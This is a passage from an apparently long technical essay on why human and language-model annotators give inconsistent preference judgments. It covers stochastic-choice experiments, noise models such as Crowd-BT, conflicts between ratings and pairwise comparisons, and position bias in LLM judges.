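They add that standard noise models are badly suited to errors on the lenient side. This is less convincing, because a model that gives each annotator their own level of strictness can account for lenient annotators, and the evidence that leniency is associated with inconsistency comes from the ratio with the ceiling problem.

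Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they call it an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve one. If a developer removed the inconsistent annotators from both the training and test data, the filtered model could score better simply because the remaining annotators are easier to predict. A fairer test would keep a random sample of all annotators for evaluation and compare the filter with removing the same number at random.

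## Careless annotators or nearly equal options

Ghafouri and colleagues argued that carelessness couldn't explain the contradictions they found, but they had no planned repeats of easy and hard items to compare. Experimenters who choose which questions to repeat can make that comparison. A careless person makes mistakes on easy and hard questions alike, whereas an attentive person changes their answer mainly when the options are nearly equal.

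### Bets on poker dice

Mosteller and Nogee published an early experiment of this kind in 1951. Moscati reports in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen received a dollar at the start of each session and repeatedly decided whether to accept bets on a game of poker dice. Losing a bet cost five cents, and winning paid between 2.5 cents and $5.07.

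The researchers treated a participant as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. Suppose he accepts a one-in-three chance of winning 12 cents on half of its showings. If refusing has a utility of 0 and losing five cents has a utility of −1, then

1/3 × U(12 cents) − 2/3 = 0,

so 12 cents has a utility of 2. The method produced a utility curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic.

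The researchers could test the estimated utilities on bets that participants accepted more or less than half the time, because they hadn't used those bets to make the estimates. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reports that participants didn't always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but they chose it more often as the difference in utility grew. Psychologists have found the same gradual increase when people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two colours they like more.

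If a participant is inconsistent only when the options are nearly equal, their curve should rise towards 100%. A careless participant's curve would also rise, but it would level off below 100%, because they would sometimes turn down even an excellent bet.

### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries with four equally likely prizes. In some questions one lottery dominated the other, some were easy even though neither lottery dominated, and four were hard. In the first part of the experiment, students saw each of the ten questions three times, far apart and without warning. Later they answered seven of them three times in a row, after being told about the repeats.

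| Type of question | Example (prizes in tokens worth 5 cents) | Students who changed their answer, repeats far apart | Students who changed their answer, repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery dominates | 98 for certain, or 103 for certain | 0–6% | 0% |
| Easy | 23, 23, 30, 30 or 5, 5, 5, 31 | 0–3% | 1–6% |
| Hard | 13, 30, 51, 81 or 19, 32, 38, 86 | 39–51% | 33–48% |

The ranges cover the individual questions of each type. Across all questions, 90% of students changed at least one answer when the repeats were far apart, and 71% did so when the repeats came in a row.

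These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from studies that show an item twice, because a third showing gives people another chance to change their answer. When three answers aren't all the same, two of the three pairs disagree. If 45% of students change their answer across three showings, the disagreement rate between two showings is therefore 30%, close to the 32% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

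Carelessness can't explain much of the switching in this experiment. Students would have to answer at random on about 4% of showings to produce a 6% rate of change on an easy question. The same carelessness would account for only about 6 percentage points of the 39 to 51% rate of change on the hard questions. But these were paid students in a supervised laboratory, so the result doesn't show how common carelessness is among crowd workers.

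One question also shows that a small difference in value doesn't always make a choice hard. Students chose between 17 tokens for certain and a lottery paying 17 or 18 with equal chances. The average payouts differ by only half a token, less than in three of the four hard questions, yet at most 6% of students changed their answer. They didn't have to trade anything off, since the lottery could never pay less. Similarly, an annotator may easily choose between two responses that are identical except for a typo, even though the typo hardly matters.

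### Switching on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students why they had changed their answers when the repeats came in a row. Of the 52 who had done so and whose replies could be classified, 79% said it was deliberate and 12% said they had changed their mind. Nobody described it as a mistake. The most common reason was spreading the risk. Of all students, 29% paid a token at least once to let a simulated coin choose for them.

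Agranov and Ortoleva use a model to explain why students might hedge even though the researchers paid each student for only one randomly selected round. In the model, a cautious person isn't sure how to value a lottery. Suppose lottery A is worth $5 by one way of valuing risk and $2 by another, while B is worth $2 and $5. The person judges each option by its lowest value, so A and B both count as $2. A coin flip between A and B is worth more than $2 by either valuation, so the person prefers it. Choosing A in some rounds and B in others has the same effect as flipping a coin, because the person doesn't know which round will count.

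When the researchers repeated one of the hard questions with ten times the stakes, 13 of 26 students still changed their answer. In further experiments, 34% of students changed their answer when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% when dividing money between themselves and two others.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people like to randomise when a researcher offers them the option, but doubt that this explains ordinary inconsistency. They note that the average payouts differed by at least 15 tokens in the easy questions and at most 7.25 in the hard ones, so the hard questions may just have been those with close payouts. They also caution that telling students about the repeats may have suggested that their answers should vary.

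In their own experiment, 103 students answered 37 lottery questions four times each, with other questions in between. The researchers used 20 separate questions to estimate each student's attitude to risk, so their measure of how close the options were didn't depend on the answers they were trying to explain. Students were inconsistent on 50% of the hard questions from the earlier study, 16% of new questions and 1.5% of the easy ones. They were more consistent when the options' estimated utilities were further apart.

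For each question, the students then filled an urn with four balls, choosing how many stood for each lottery. A student who wanted a three-in-four chance of lottery A could use three A balls, or choose A in three of the four repeats. Students chose a mixture in 945 of 3,811 cases (25%), but the mixture matched their repeated choices in only 15% of those cases.

Students who randomised would often miss an exact match by chance, just as four coin flips often don't give two heads. But if they had randomised with the probabilities they later chose, about 40% of cases would still have matched. Only 25% would have had four identical answers, compared with 61% in the data. A wish to randomise therefore explains the repeated choices poorly, though it may have contributed, because students chose a mixture in about half of the cases where their repeated answers had varied.

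In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), most participants chose to randomise in most questions, and over wide ranges of values. This suggests that people randomise even when they aren't nearly indifferent. But every question offered randomising as an answer, and most annotation projects don't offer that option.

Annotators are less likely to switch their choice deliberately when they don't expect repeats, and they have little reason to hedge if their pay doesn't depend on which response they choose. An annotator who recognises a repeated pair could still decide to pick the other response the second time, so projects that want to measure consistency should keep repeats apart and not tell annotators which pairs are repeats.

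### Response times

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains why answers to close questions are both slower and less consistent. It assumes that people collect noisy evidence until it clearly favours one option. If X(t) is the evidence for A at time t, then

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α × (value of A − value of B) + random noise,

where α sets how fast the evidence builds up. The person chooses A once X reaches an upper limit and B once it reaches a lower one. A large difference in value pushes X quickly to the correct limit. With a small difference, X wanders for longer and is more likely to reach the wrong one.

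In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, students took a median of 10 seconds to answer a hard question the first time they saw it and 4 seconds to answer an easy one. On hard questions, students who changed their answers generally took about as long as those who didn't, which is further evidence against carelessness.

When students saw a hard question three times in a row, their median response time fell from 7 seconds on the first showing to 2 seconds on the others. Agranov and Ortoleva found that 2 seconds was no longer than students took to repeat an obvious choice, so the students probably weren't reconsidering the hard question. The faster answers are consistent with a plan to switch between options, but *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* points out that people also speed up as they become familiar with a task.

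Response times can also help establish which option a person prefers. Suppose an annotator chooses A in 60 of 100 showings. Under most models, this implies that the annotator values A more, but that inference depends on how the noise is distributed. If A seems better by 1 point in those 60 showings and B seems better by 3 points in the other 40, then B is better by 0.6 points on average.

*Time Will Tell* proposes a test that doesn't require an assumption about the noise, only that people choose faster when the difference they perceive is larger. Let p be the share of showings on which the annotator chooses A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices made within t seconds. If p is above one half and

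(1 − p) × F_B(t) ≤ p × F_A(t)

for every t, the annotator values A at least as much as B. In other words, at every point on the clock, the annotator must have made at least as many A choices as B choices. If they made 12 A choices and 10 B choices within three seconds, the condition holds at that point. If they made 12 A choices and 20 B choices, it fails, because the rarer choice of B may reflect a stronger preference.

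This test requires showing annotators the same pair many times, which would be too expensive for most annotation projects. Some AI responses also take much longer to read than others, so a slow answer may only mean that the text was long. Answer times are most useful for catching annotators who answer before they could have read the responses.

### Ten people, three days later

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs of AI responses a second time. If a is the rate of agreement, the formula for expected agreement from the first section gives the chance p of choosing the usual favourite:

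p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

| First answer | Same side three days later | 95% interval for agreement | p | Range for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41–74% | 0.71 | 0.50–0.85 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60–84% | 0.85 | 0.72–0.91 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57–77% | 0.80 | 0.68–0.87 |

The conversion assumes that p is the same for every pair in a row of the table, that it stayed the same for three days, and that participants didn't remember their first answers. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 75 judgments as independent even though each person supplied several.

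A difference this large between "slightly" and "much" would arise by chance about 17% of the time, so the study is only weak evidence that the annotators were nearly indifferent.

The conversion also counts a later answer of "about the same" as a change of sides. In the main data, 18% of answers were ties. If 18% of the second answers were also ties, regardless of the first answer, only about 14% of the repeats would be reversals from one response to the other. When participants picked a side, they would then have chosen their usual favourite about 91% of the time, rather than 80%.

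The 26% disagreement on "much better" choices is harder to attribute to near-indifference, since these participants had said that the difference was large. Some may have answered carelessly, though the researchers had removed people who failed attention checks. Some "much better" answers may instead have come from a passing impression that had faded three days later. Participants gave the strength and direction of their preference in the same answer, so the same noise affects both. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* avoided this problem by using separate questions to estimate how close the options were.

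### Telling the two apart with a model

A model can allow for both causes by giving each annotator their own parameters. One option is a slope β on the difference in value d:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)).

An annotator with a low slope is less sensitive to differences, but still gets the pair right if the difference is large enough. Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley-Terry model for crowdsourced comparisons, instead gives each annotator a reliability η:

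P(A over B) = η × q + (1 − η) × (1 − q),

where q is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. An annotator with η = 1 follows the ordinary model, and one with η = 0.5 answers at random. Answering at random on a fifth of showings corresponds to η = 0.9.

| Difference in value, d | Chooses the better response: slope 0.5 | Chooses the better response: reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
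| 2 | 73% | 80% |
| 4 | 88% | 89% |
| 8 | 98% | 90% |

The two models are almost indistinguishable at d = 4. At d = 8, the annotator with the low slope makes few errors, while the unreliable one still errs 10% of the time. We therefore need some very easy pairs to tell the models apart.

Two hypothetical annotators, Dana and Eli, judge equal numbers of easy and close pairs. Dana always pays attention, but the close pairs seem nearly equal to her. Eli has a clear favourite in every pair, but answers at random on 30% of showings.

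| | Easy pairs | Close pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: chance of choosing her favourite | 98% | 62% | |
| Dana: agreement on repeats | 96% | 53% | 74.5% |
| Eli: chance of choosing his favourite | 85% | 85% | |
| Eli: agreement on repeats | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |

Eli and Dana have identical overall agreement, but if only easy pairs are repeated, about 16 repeats are enough to give a 5% significance test an 80% chance of distinguishing them.

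Neither parameter alone describes Eli. If Dana's slope is 1, Eli's answers imply a slope of 0.45 on the easy pairs and 3.5 on the close ones. With η alone, Crowd-BT can't give Eli more than a 62% chance of choosing his favourite on the close pairs. A model with both parameters can describe him as very sensitive to differences (a steep slope) but often inattentive (η = 0.85).

### Close for the crowd, clear for one person

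These models require an estimate of which pairs are close. A developer would usually get this estimate from everyone's answers, but a pair can divide annotators even though each person has a clear preference. If half of the annotators strongly prefer formal responses and the other half strongly prefer casual ones, the average difference in value is zero.

Agranov and Ortoleva designed their hard questions so that people would divide about evenly between the two lotteries. If every student had been indifferent, only 25% would have given the same answer three times. When the repeats were far apart, between 49% and 61% did so on each question. Many students therefore had a fairly stable preference on a question that divided the group.

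The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the response with more detail, but one person doesn't care about detail. That person will often change their answer on a pair that looks easy, and a model based on the crowd's scores will classify that person as careless.

Crowd-BT handles minority tastes particularly badly. If the crowd prefers A with probability 0.9 and one annotator prefers B with probability 0.9, the model fits this annotator best with η = 0 and counts each of their votes for B as evidence for A. That makes sense if the annotator has mixed up the buttons, but not if they have a different taste. The annotator would agree with themselves on 82% of repeats, so repeated items would at least show that they aren't answering at random.

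Projects can reduce the problem by choosing easy pairs whose answer doesn't depend on taste, such as a sensible response against one that ignores the question. Otherwise they need enough judgments from each annotator to estimate that person's values.

### What to do with the contradictory labels

Annotators who change their answers on close pairs don't necessarily harm a reward model. If people choose A with probability p, the training loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(p/(1 − p)). For Dana's close pairs this gap is 0.49, which equals her true difference in value. The model learns from contradictory answers that the difference is small.

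Carelessness distorts the scores. Suppose the true difference is 3.89, so that attentive annotators choose A 98% of the time. If annotators answer at random on 30% of showings, they choose A only 84% of the time, and the fitted difference falls to 1.63.

A project could show every pair twice and drop those on which the annotator changed their answer. The odds of A among the remaining pairs are then p²/(1 − p)², which exactly doubles the fitted difference:

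| Labels used | Close pair, true difference 0.49 | Easy pair with 30% random answers, true difference 3.89 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.49 | 1.63 |
| Only repeats with the same answer | 0.98 | 3.26 |

Dropping contradictory answers thus partly corrects for carelessness but exaggerates differences on close pairs. The project would also lose 47% of Dana's close pairs.

Down-weighting gives suspect labels less influence. Halving the weight of every label on a pair doesn't change the best-fitting difference for that pair, because votes for A and for B lose the same proportion of their weight. Halving the weight of only the careless annotators' labels helps somewhat. If they supply half of the labels on the easy pair and attentive annotators the rest, the fitted difference rises from 2.3 to 2.6. Removing the careless labels would restore it to 3.89, provided the project has correctly identified who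 was careless.

A tie option lets annotators say directly that two responses seem nearly equal. A developer can count a tie as half a vote for each response, which brings their scores closer together. Discarding ties loses this information. But a tie option also gives careless annotators an easy way to finish, so a project should check whether anyone uses it on pairs where one response is obviously better.

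These calculations treat each pair separately, but a real reward model learns from many pairs at once, so evidence from trained models is more informative. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, collected crowd preferences on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. Training only on examples with high agreement between annotators did not meaningfully improve the policies (the programs that control the movements), possibly because noisy labels still put the options in the right order on average, as in both rows of the table.

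This result is about agreement between annotators rather than self-agreement, and language models may respond differently. Still, it is consistent with OpenAI's summarisation project, where excluding workers with lower agreement didn't improve the reward model either.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" choices, which reduced 673 preferences to 291. Its model predicted 72.8% of them correctly. If participants chose their favourite 85% of the time on every such pair, a better model could gain about 12 points. If they were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the others, no model could exceed about 74%, and this one would already be close to that limit.

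## Ratings and direct comparisons of the same AI responses

Instead of repeating a question, a project can ask about the same preference in two ways, as decision analysts did with certainty and probability equivalents. For AI responses, annotators usually either score each response separately or choose between two. If response A scores 5 and B scores 6, a direct comparison should favour B.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran the first large test of whether ratings and direct comparisons agree. They used Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the responses from 1 to 7 and compared them in pairs, which produced 42,000 pairs with both kinds of judgment. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs in both ways. The scores and the comparisons disagreed on 59% of the workers' pairs and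 58% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's (rounded to 60% in the abstract).

### What the 60% consists of

A comparison could end in "response 1", "response 2" or "equal", and two identical scores also counted as "equal". These are the results for people, as percentages of the 500 pairs:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
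| Response 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and direct comparisons agree on 40.6% of pairs, the sum of the diagonal. On another 45.0%, which is three-quarters of all disagreements, one method gives "equal" and the other gives a winner. The two methods give opposite winners on only 14.2% of pairs, or 34% of the pairs where both give a winner.

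Outright contradictions are thus much rarer than the headline figure suggests, but agreement is only slightly above chance. If the scores and comparisons were unrelated, with each answer as common as it is in the table, they would still agree on 33% of pairs. The observed agreement of 40.6% gives a kappa of only 0.11.

A tie also means different things in the two methods. With ratings, two responses tie whenever they separately receive the same score, even if nobody considers them equal. The comparison form had an "equally good/bad" button, which annotators were told to use sparingly.

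GPT-3.5-Turbo had no "equal" option. Bansal and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the responses in both orders, and recorded "equal" if the model's choice changed. This happened on 47.1% of pairs, so many of the "equal" results may reflect position bias. The model's ratings tied on 57.4% of pairs because it gave most responses a 5 or a 6. Its ratings and comparisons favored opposite responses on 8.9% of all pairs, which was 38% of the pairs where both methods produced a winner.

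### Two groups of people

Thirteen workers gave the scores and another 13 made the comparisons, so the results for people don't show whether annotators agree with themselves. The 60% figure mixes disagreement between methods with disagreement between people.

The scores for the two responses in a pair may also have come from different workers, some stricter than others. Strictness can vary a lot even among specialists. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5, and the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. (Zhao and colleagues also describe the scores and comparisons in the 2023 study as coming from the same annotators, which its appendix contradicts.)

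Bansal and colleagues had four workers make each comparison, then checked the fourth worker's answer against the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement by this measure was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. So scores and comparisons from different people agreed about as well as comparisons from different people did.

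This comparison isn't quite fair because the table combines three people's answers on each side. Combined answers are less noisy than one person's, so they should agree more often if the methods are equivalent. Changing the method may therefore have caused some disagreement, but we can't tell how much.

### The same people using both methods

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people rate and directly compare the same AI responses. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic. Two annotators scored each response in a pair from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and with the items reshuffled, chose the better response or "no preference".

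The published agreement rates allow a comparison with the 2023 results:

| Judgments compared | Same answer | Only one says "equal" | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and comparisons, different people (2023) | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Scores and comparisons, GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) | 42% | 49% | 9% |
| Scores and comparisons, same person (2025) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Scores from two people (2025) | 54% | 32% | 14% |
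| Comparisons from two people (2025) | 59% | 22% | 19% |

People who used both methods contradicted themselves outright on 12% of pairs, while two people who both made comparisons contradicted each other on 19%. Among the pairs where both of a person's methods picked a winner, the reversal rate must be between 17% and 23%, depending on how often both methods gave "equal". This is well below the 34% in the 2023 study, as we would expect if some of that study's reversals came from using different people for the two methods.

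Dsouza and Kovatchev go further and conclude that the two methods may measure different things, partly because agreement between methods was weaker than agreement within a method. But in the full data, one person's answers under the two methods agree with a kappa of 0.50, while two people using the same method agree with a kappa of about 0.4. The order reverses only after the researchers remove the items on which two annotators disagreed most, which necessarily raises agreement between people.

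Their other reason is that people disagreed on different items when scoring than when comparing. The overlap between the two sets of most disputed items was only 25%. However, each item had only two annotators, and whether two people disagree is partly luck, so the overlap could be low even if the same items were difficult under both methods.

These annotators did not repeat the task with the method unchanged. If they would have reversed 12% of their comparisons anyway, changing the method caused no additional reversals. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the method stayed the same, 32% of answers changed after three days, including changes to "about the same". That is not far below the 40% of answers that changed between methods here, but the people, responses and scales were all different.

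Zhao and colleagues came closer to the necessary design, but with paintings instead of AI responses. Their experts scored 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, rested for two days, and then compared pairs. Each expert also judged 30 pairs twice and gave the same answer on 78% to 93% of them. The experts agreed with each other more in comparisons than in scores, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear advantage for either method. But Zhao and colleagues focus on agreement between experts and don't check each expert's comparisons against that expert's own scores. An analyst with both sets of data could calculate how many more contradictions occur when an expert switches methods than when an expert repeats the same comparison.

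### Close pairs or different criteria

Bansal and colleagues propose that conflicts arise when two responses are close in quality, and that people then focus on different qualities depending on whether they are rating or comparing. To support the first claim, they report the average score gap among pairs with different scores. For human annotators, the gap was 1.58 points when the comparison agreed with the scores and 1.28 when it favoured the lower-scored response. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gaps were 1.22 and 1.12.

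These differences are small, and random noise would also produce them, since it reverses close pairs more easily than distant ones. Noise could also account for the 34% reversal rate. If each choice has a 0.78 probability of going to the usual favourite, two independent choices between the same responses differ 34% of the time.

The evidence that annotators use different criteria for ratings and comparisons comes from written explanations. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with rules about length and wording. Neither response followed all the rules. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second, and one explained that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" while the first was boring. The people who scored each response separately gave the second a 2 for breaking the rules and the first a 4.

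Different people gave these explanations, so they may just have had different tastes. But one person could plausibly make both judgments, because a dull response is more noticeable next to a lively one, while someone reading a response on its own is more likely to check it against the instructions. In this example, the comparison favoured the denser response, whereas the abstract describes people scoring denser responses higher but choosing the more accurate one in comparisons.

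In a further experiment, annotators saw both responses side by side but scored each from 1 to 7 instead of choosing one. These scores ranked the responses differently from the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same rate of disagreement as between separate scores and choices. So the conflict doesn't depend on asking for a choice rather than a number. Either seeing the responses together changes what people notice, or the separate scores are so noisy that they disagree with any second measurement. A second round of separate scores could have distinguished these explanations.

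### Style and near-indifference in language-model judges

Researchers can test the criteria explanation more directly with language-model judges, because they can change one feature of a response and run the same judge again. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, wrote instructions with formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. They rewrote responses that followed every rule to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without breaking any of the rules. They told four open-weight judges to consider only the formatting.

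The original and the rewritten response should tie. When the judges scored them separately from 1 to 7, the two tied in 85% to 93% of cases. When the judges compared them directly, they could answer "tie" but did so only 2% to 7% of the time.

In a second test, the researchers took existing responses to open-ended questions and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower. The judge then switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the responses separately.

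Some of this difference may come from the scale. A rewrite that raises a response from "slightly worse" to "slightly better" changes the winner of a comparison but may not move a score by a whole point. A confident rewrite of an open-ended answer may also be a real improvement. A third test partly answers these objections. The researchers took responses that broke one or two formatting rules and made them more assertive. Judges became much worse at picking the correct response in comparisons, but their separate scores remained about as accurate as before. Because those scores still reflected correctness, their resistance to style wasn't just a result of a coarse scale. This is good evidence that comparisons can lead at least these judges to apply different criteria.

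*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) supports the other part of the explanation, that the responses are close. It had two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare responses repeatedly and also score them on a ten-point scale. The average gap in scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. On many questions with almost no gap, the judge often changed its winner between repeats. A comparison that conflicts with the scores on such a question may not reflect any criterion, because the next run could produce the opposite winner.

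### Can a coarse scale create the conflict?

A coarse rating scale can create ties, but it can't reverse an order by itself. If an annotator values response A at 5.4 and response B at 4.6 and rounds to whole numbers, both score 5, even though A wins a direct comparison. If B scores higher than A, something other than rounding must have changed.

In the 2023 human data, rounding could therefore explain only the pairs with equal scores and a clear winner in the comparison, which make up 27.5% of all pairs and slightly less than half of the disagreements. It can't explain the 14.2% of pairs where the comparison favored the lower-scored response, or the 17.5% where the scores differed but the comparison was "equal". Someone who considers one response a whole point better should also see a difference when the two are side by side.

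*PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether language-model judges can recognise appropriate use of a user's history. Each of its 403 pairs contains one appropriate response and one with a specific error. When five judges scored the responses separately from 1 to 5, they scored the appropriate response higher in 63.0% of cases and the worse response higher in about 1%. In the other 35.9%, the coarse scale hid the difference and both responses got the same score. In direct comparisons, the judges picked the appropriate response 89.0% of the time.

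In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether finer rating scales reduce conflicts between ratings and direct comparisons. They describe a conflict as a lower-scored response winning the comparison, but their conflict rate also includes every pair where only one method gives a tie. With a five-point scale, the rate ranged from 23% to 37% across four judges.

They tried a 100-point scale, and then a combined method that also weights each possible score by the probability a judge assigns to it. For example, if a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 80 and 40% to a score of 90, the combined method records 84 instead of 80.

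| Judge | Conflicts, 5 points | Conflicts, 100 points | Conflicts, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The 100-point scale removed between a seventh and a quarter of the conflicts, and the combined method removed at most about a third. Most conflicts remained with finer scores, although Wang and colleagues attribute the conflicts mainly to information lost in coarse scores.

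The remaining conflicts aren't necessarily reversals either. Like Bansal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues recorded a tie when a judge changed its choice after an order swap. Finer scores tie less often, although their method still produced a noticeable number of ties. A pair counts as a conflict if its comparison ended in a tie but its scores differ. If 15% of comparisons end in a tie and the scores tie on only a third of those pairs, the conflict rate is at least 10%, even if every other pair matches. Their method includes an optional tolerance that treats close scores as equal. Reporting reversals separately from ties would make it easier to see what a finer scale achieves.

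Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested automatic annotators, but mostly to compare them with people. They used each of eight small language models to calculate how predictable the responses were, and treated the more predictable one as preferred. These labels matched people's comparisons better than they matched people's scores, but only moderately well. When they instead prompted four of the models for scores and comparisons, the results matched people's judgments even less well. These experiments suggest that a model's labels can't replace people's scores or comparisons, but they don't measure how often a model's own scores and comparisons conflict.

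### The method can decide which model wins

Bansal and colleagues went on to train one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, by one method or the other. The table gives the increase in Alpaca's win rate over picking one of its responses at random:

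| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Separate scores | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons gained more. When they scored responses instead, the reward model trained on scores gained more, but only by 0.7 points (second row). With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the scores didn't clearly favour either model.

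The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator. With reward models built on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, these were the win rates against DaVinci-003:

| How GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the responses | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 43.9% | 47.3% |
| Separate scores | 47.7% | 42.0% |

The two kinds of reward model also learn differently, since one predicts a score and the other predicts a winner. To rule this out as the cause, the researchers converted the scores into winners and trained both reward models in the same way. The model trained on the converted scores still did better when judged by scores (46% against 42%) and slightly worse when judged by comparisons (45% against 47.3%).

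The change of winner is better evidence of a real difference between the methods than the 60% disagreement rate. If scores and comparisons measured the same quality with different amounts of noise, the same reward model should win under both evaluations. A change of winner suggests that each method also rewards something the other doesn't. In the second table, however, GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training data and the evaluation, so a reward model could have learned a peculiarity of how GPT-3.5-Turbo scores responses and then benefited from it in the evaluation. The human evaluation avoids that problem, but the change of winner there isn't statistically clear.

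Style can also affect a ranking of several models. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models by having Llama-3.3-70B judge their answers, then rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a more assertive tone. Those models rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons but moved less in the one based on scores. Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring answers separately for tasks with a definite criterion, such as following instructions. However, separate scoring produced many ties in *PersEvalBench*, which is a drawback when the differences are small but real.

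A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation may not notice this kind of bias. If comparing responses leads annotators to favour an assertive tone, the reward model will learn to reward that tone, and a more assertive model will look like an improvement in the evaluation. The developer could check for this by having annotators score a sample of the same responses separately, but would also need to repeat some comparisons and some scores to measure how much each varies when the method stays the same.

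## Order swaps with human and language-model judges

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo often changed its choice after an order swap, but some of those changes could have happened without the swap. To separate position bias from noise, researchers also have to repeat some pairs in their original order.

### Adding position to the noise model

Suppose that coming first adds b to a response's apparent value. The probability of choosing A is then

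- 1/(1 + exp(−(d + b))) when A comes first
- 1/(1 + exp(−(d − b))) when A comes second.

A negative b favours the second position. An order term of this kind works like home advantage in sport. Davidson and Beaver added one to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977.

A judge with no preference (d = 0) and b = 2 picks the response shown first 88% of the time. If the pair appears twice in the same order, the judge picks the same response both times with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 79%. If the order is swapped the second time, the judge picks the same response only if it chooses the first position once and the second position once, which has probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21%.

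| Preference, d | Position advantage, b | Same winner, same order | Same winner after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 79% | 21% |
| 2 | 0 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 50% |

(The same-order figures average over both possible orders.)

When items are repeated in the same order, a judge that responds only to position and a judge with a clear preference both agree with themselves 79% of the time, so the repeat can't distinguish them. A swap alone can't distinguish a judge that chooses at random from one with a clear preference and an equally strong position bias, since both agree with themselves 50% of the time.

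The two checks together do better. If p₁ is the chance of choosing A when it comes first and p₂ the chance when it comes second, then

same-order agreement − agreement after a swap = (p₁ − p₂)².

The difference is zero only if position has no effect. But squaring removes the sign, so we also need to count which position benefits.

### Fifteen judges

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 language-model judges. The judges compared answers from about 40 models on two benchmarks, MTBench (general questions) and DevBench (software development). The researchers used three measures:

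1. Repetition stability is the share of identical trials that give the most common answer, averaged over questions. They ran three trials per question.
2. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same response wins in both orders.
3. Preference fairness runs from −1 (the first position always wins) to 1 (the second always wins), with 0 for no net bias.

With two possible answers, their formula for preference fairness simplifies to the share of pairs on which the second position wins both times minus the share on which the first position does.

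Repetition stability isn't directly comparable with position consistency. A judge who flips a coin averages 0.75 on repetition stability, because at least two of three flips always match. With two possible answers, the chance that two showings agree is 2 × stability − 1. The table uses this chance to put both checks on the same scale.

| Judge and benchmark | Repetition stability | Same winner, same order | Same winner after a swap | Preference fairness |
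|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MTBench | 0.97 | 94% | 82% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MTBench | 1.00 | 100% | 76% | −0.12 |
| o1-mini, MTBench | 0.90 | 80% | 76% | −0.04 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash, MTBench | 1.00 | 100% | 67% | 0.07 |
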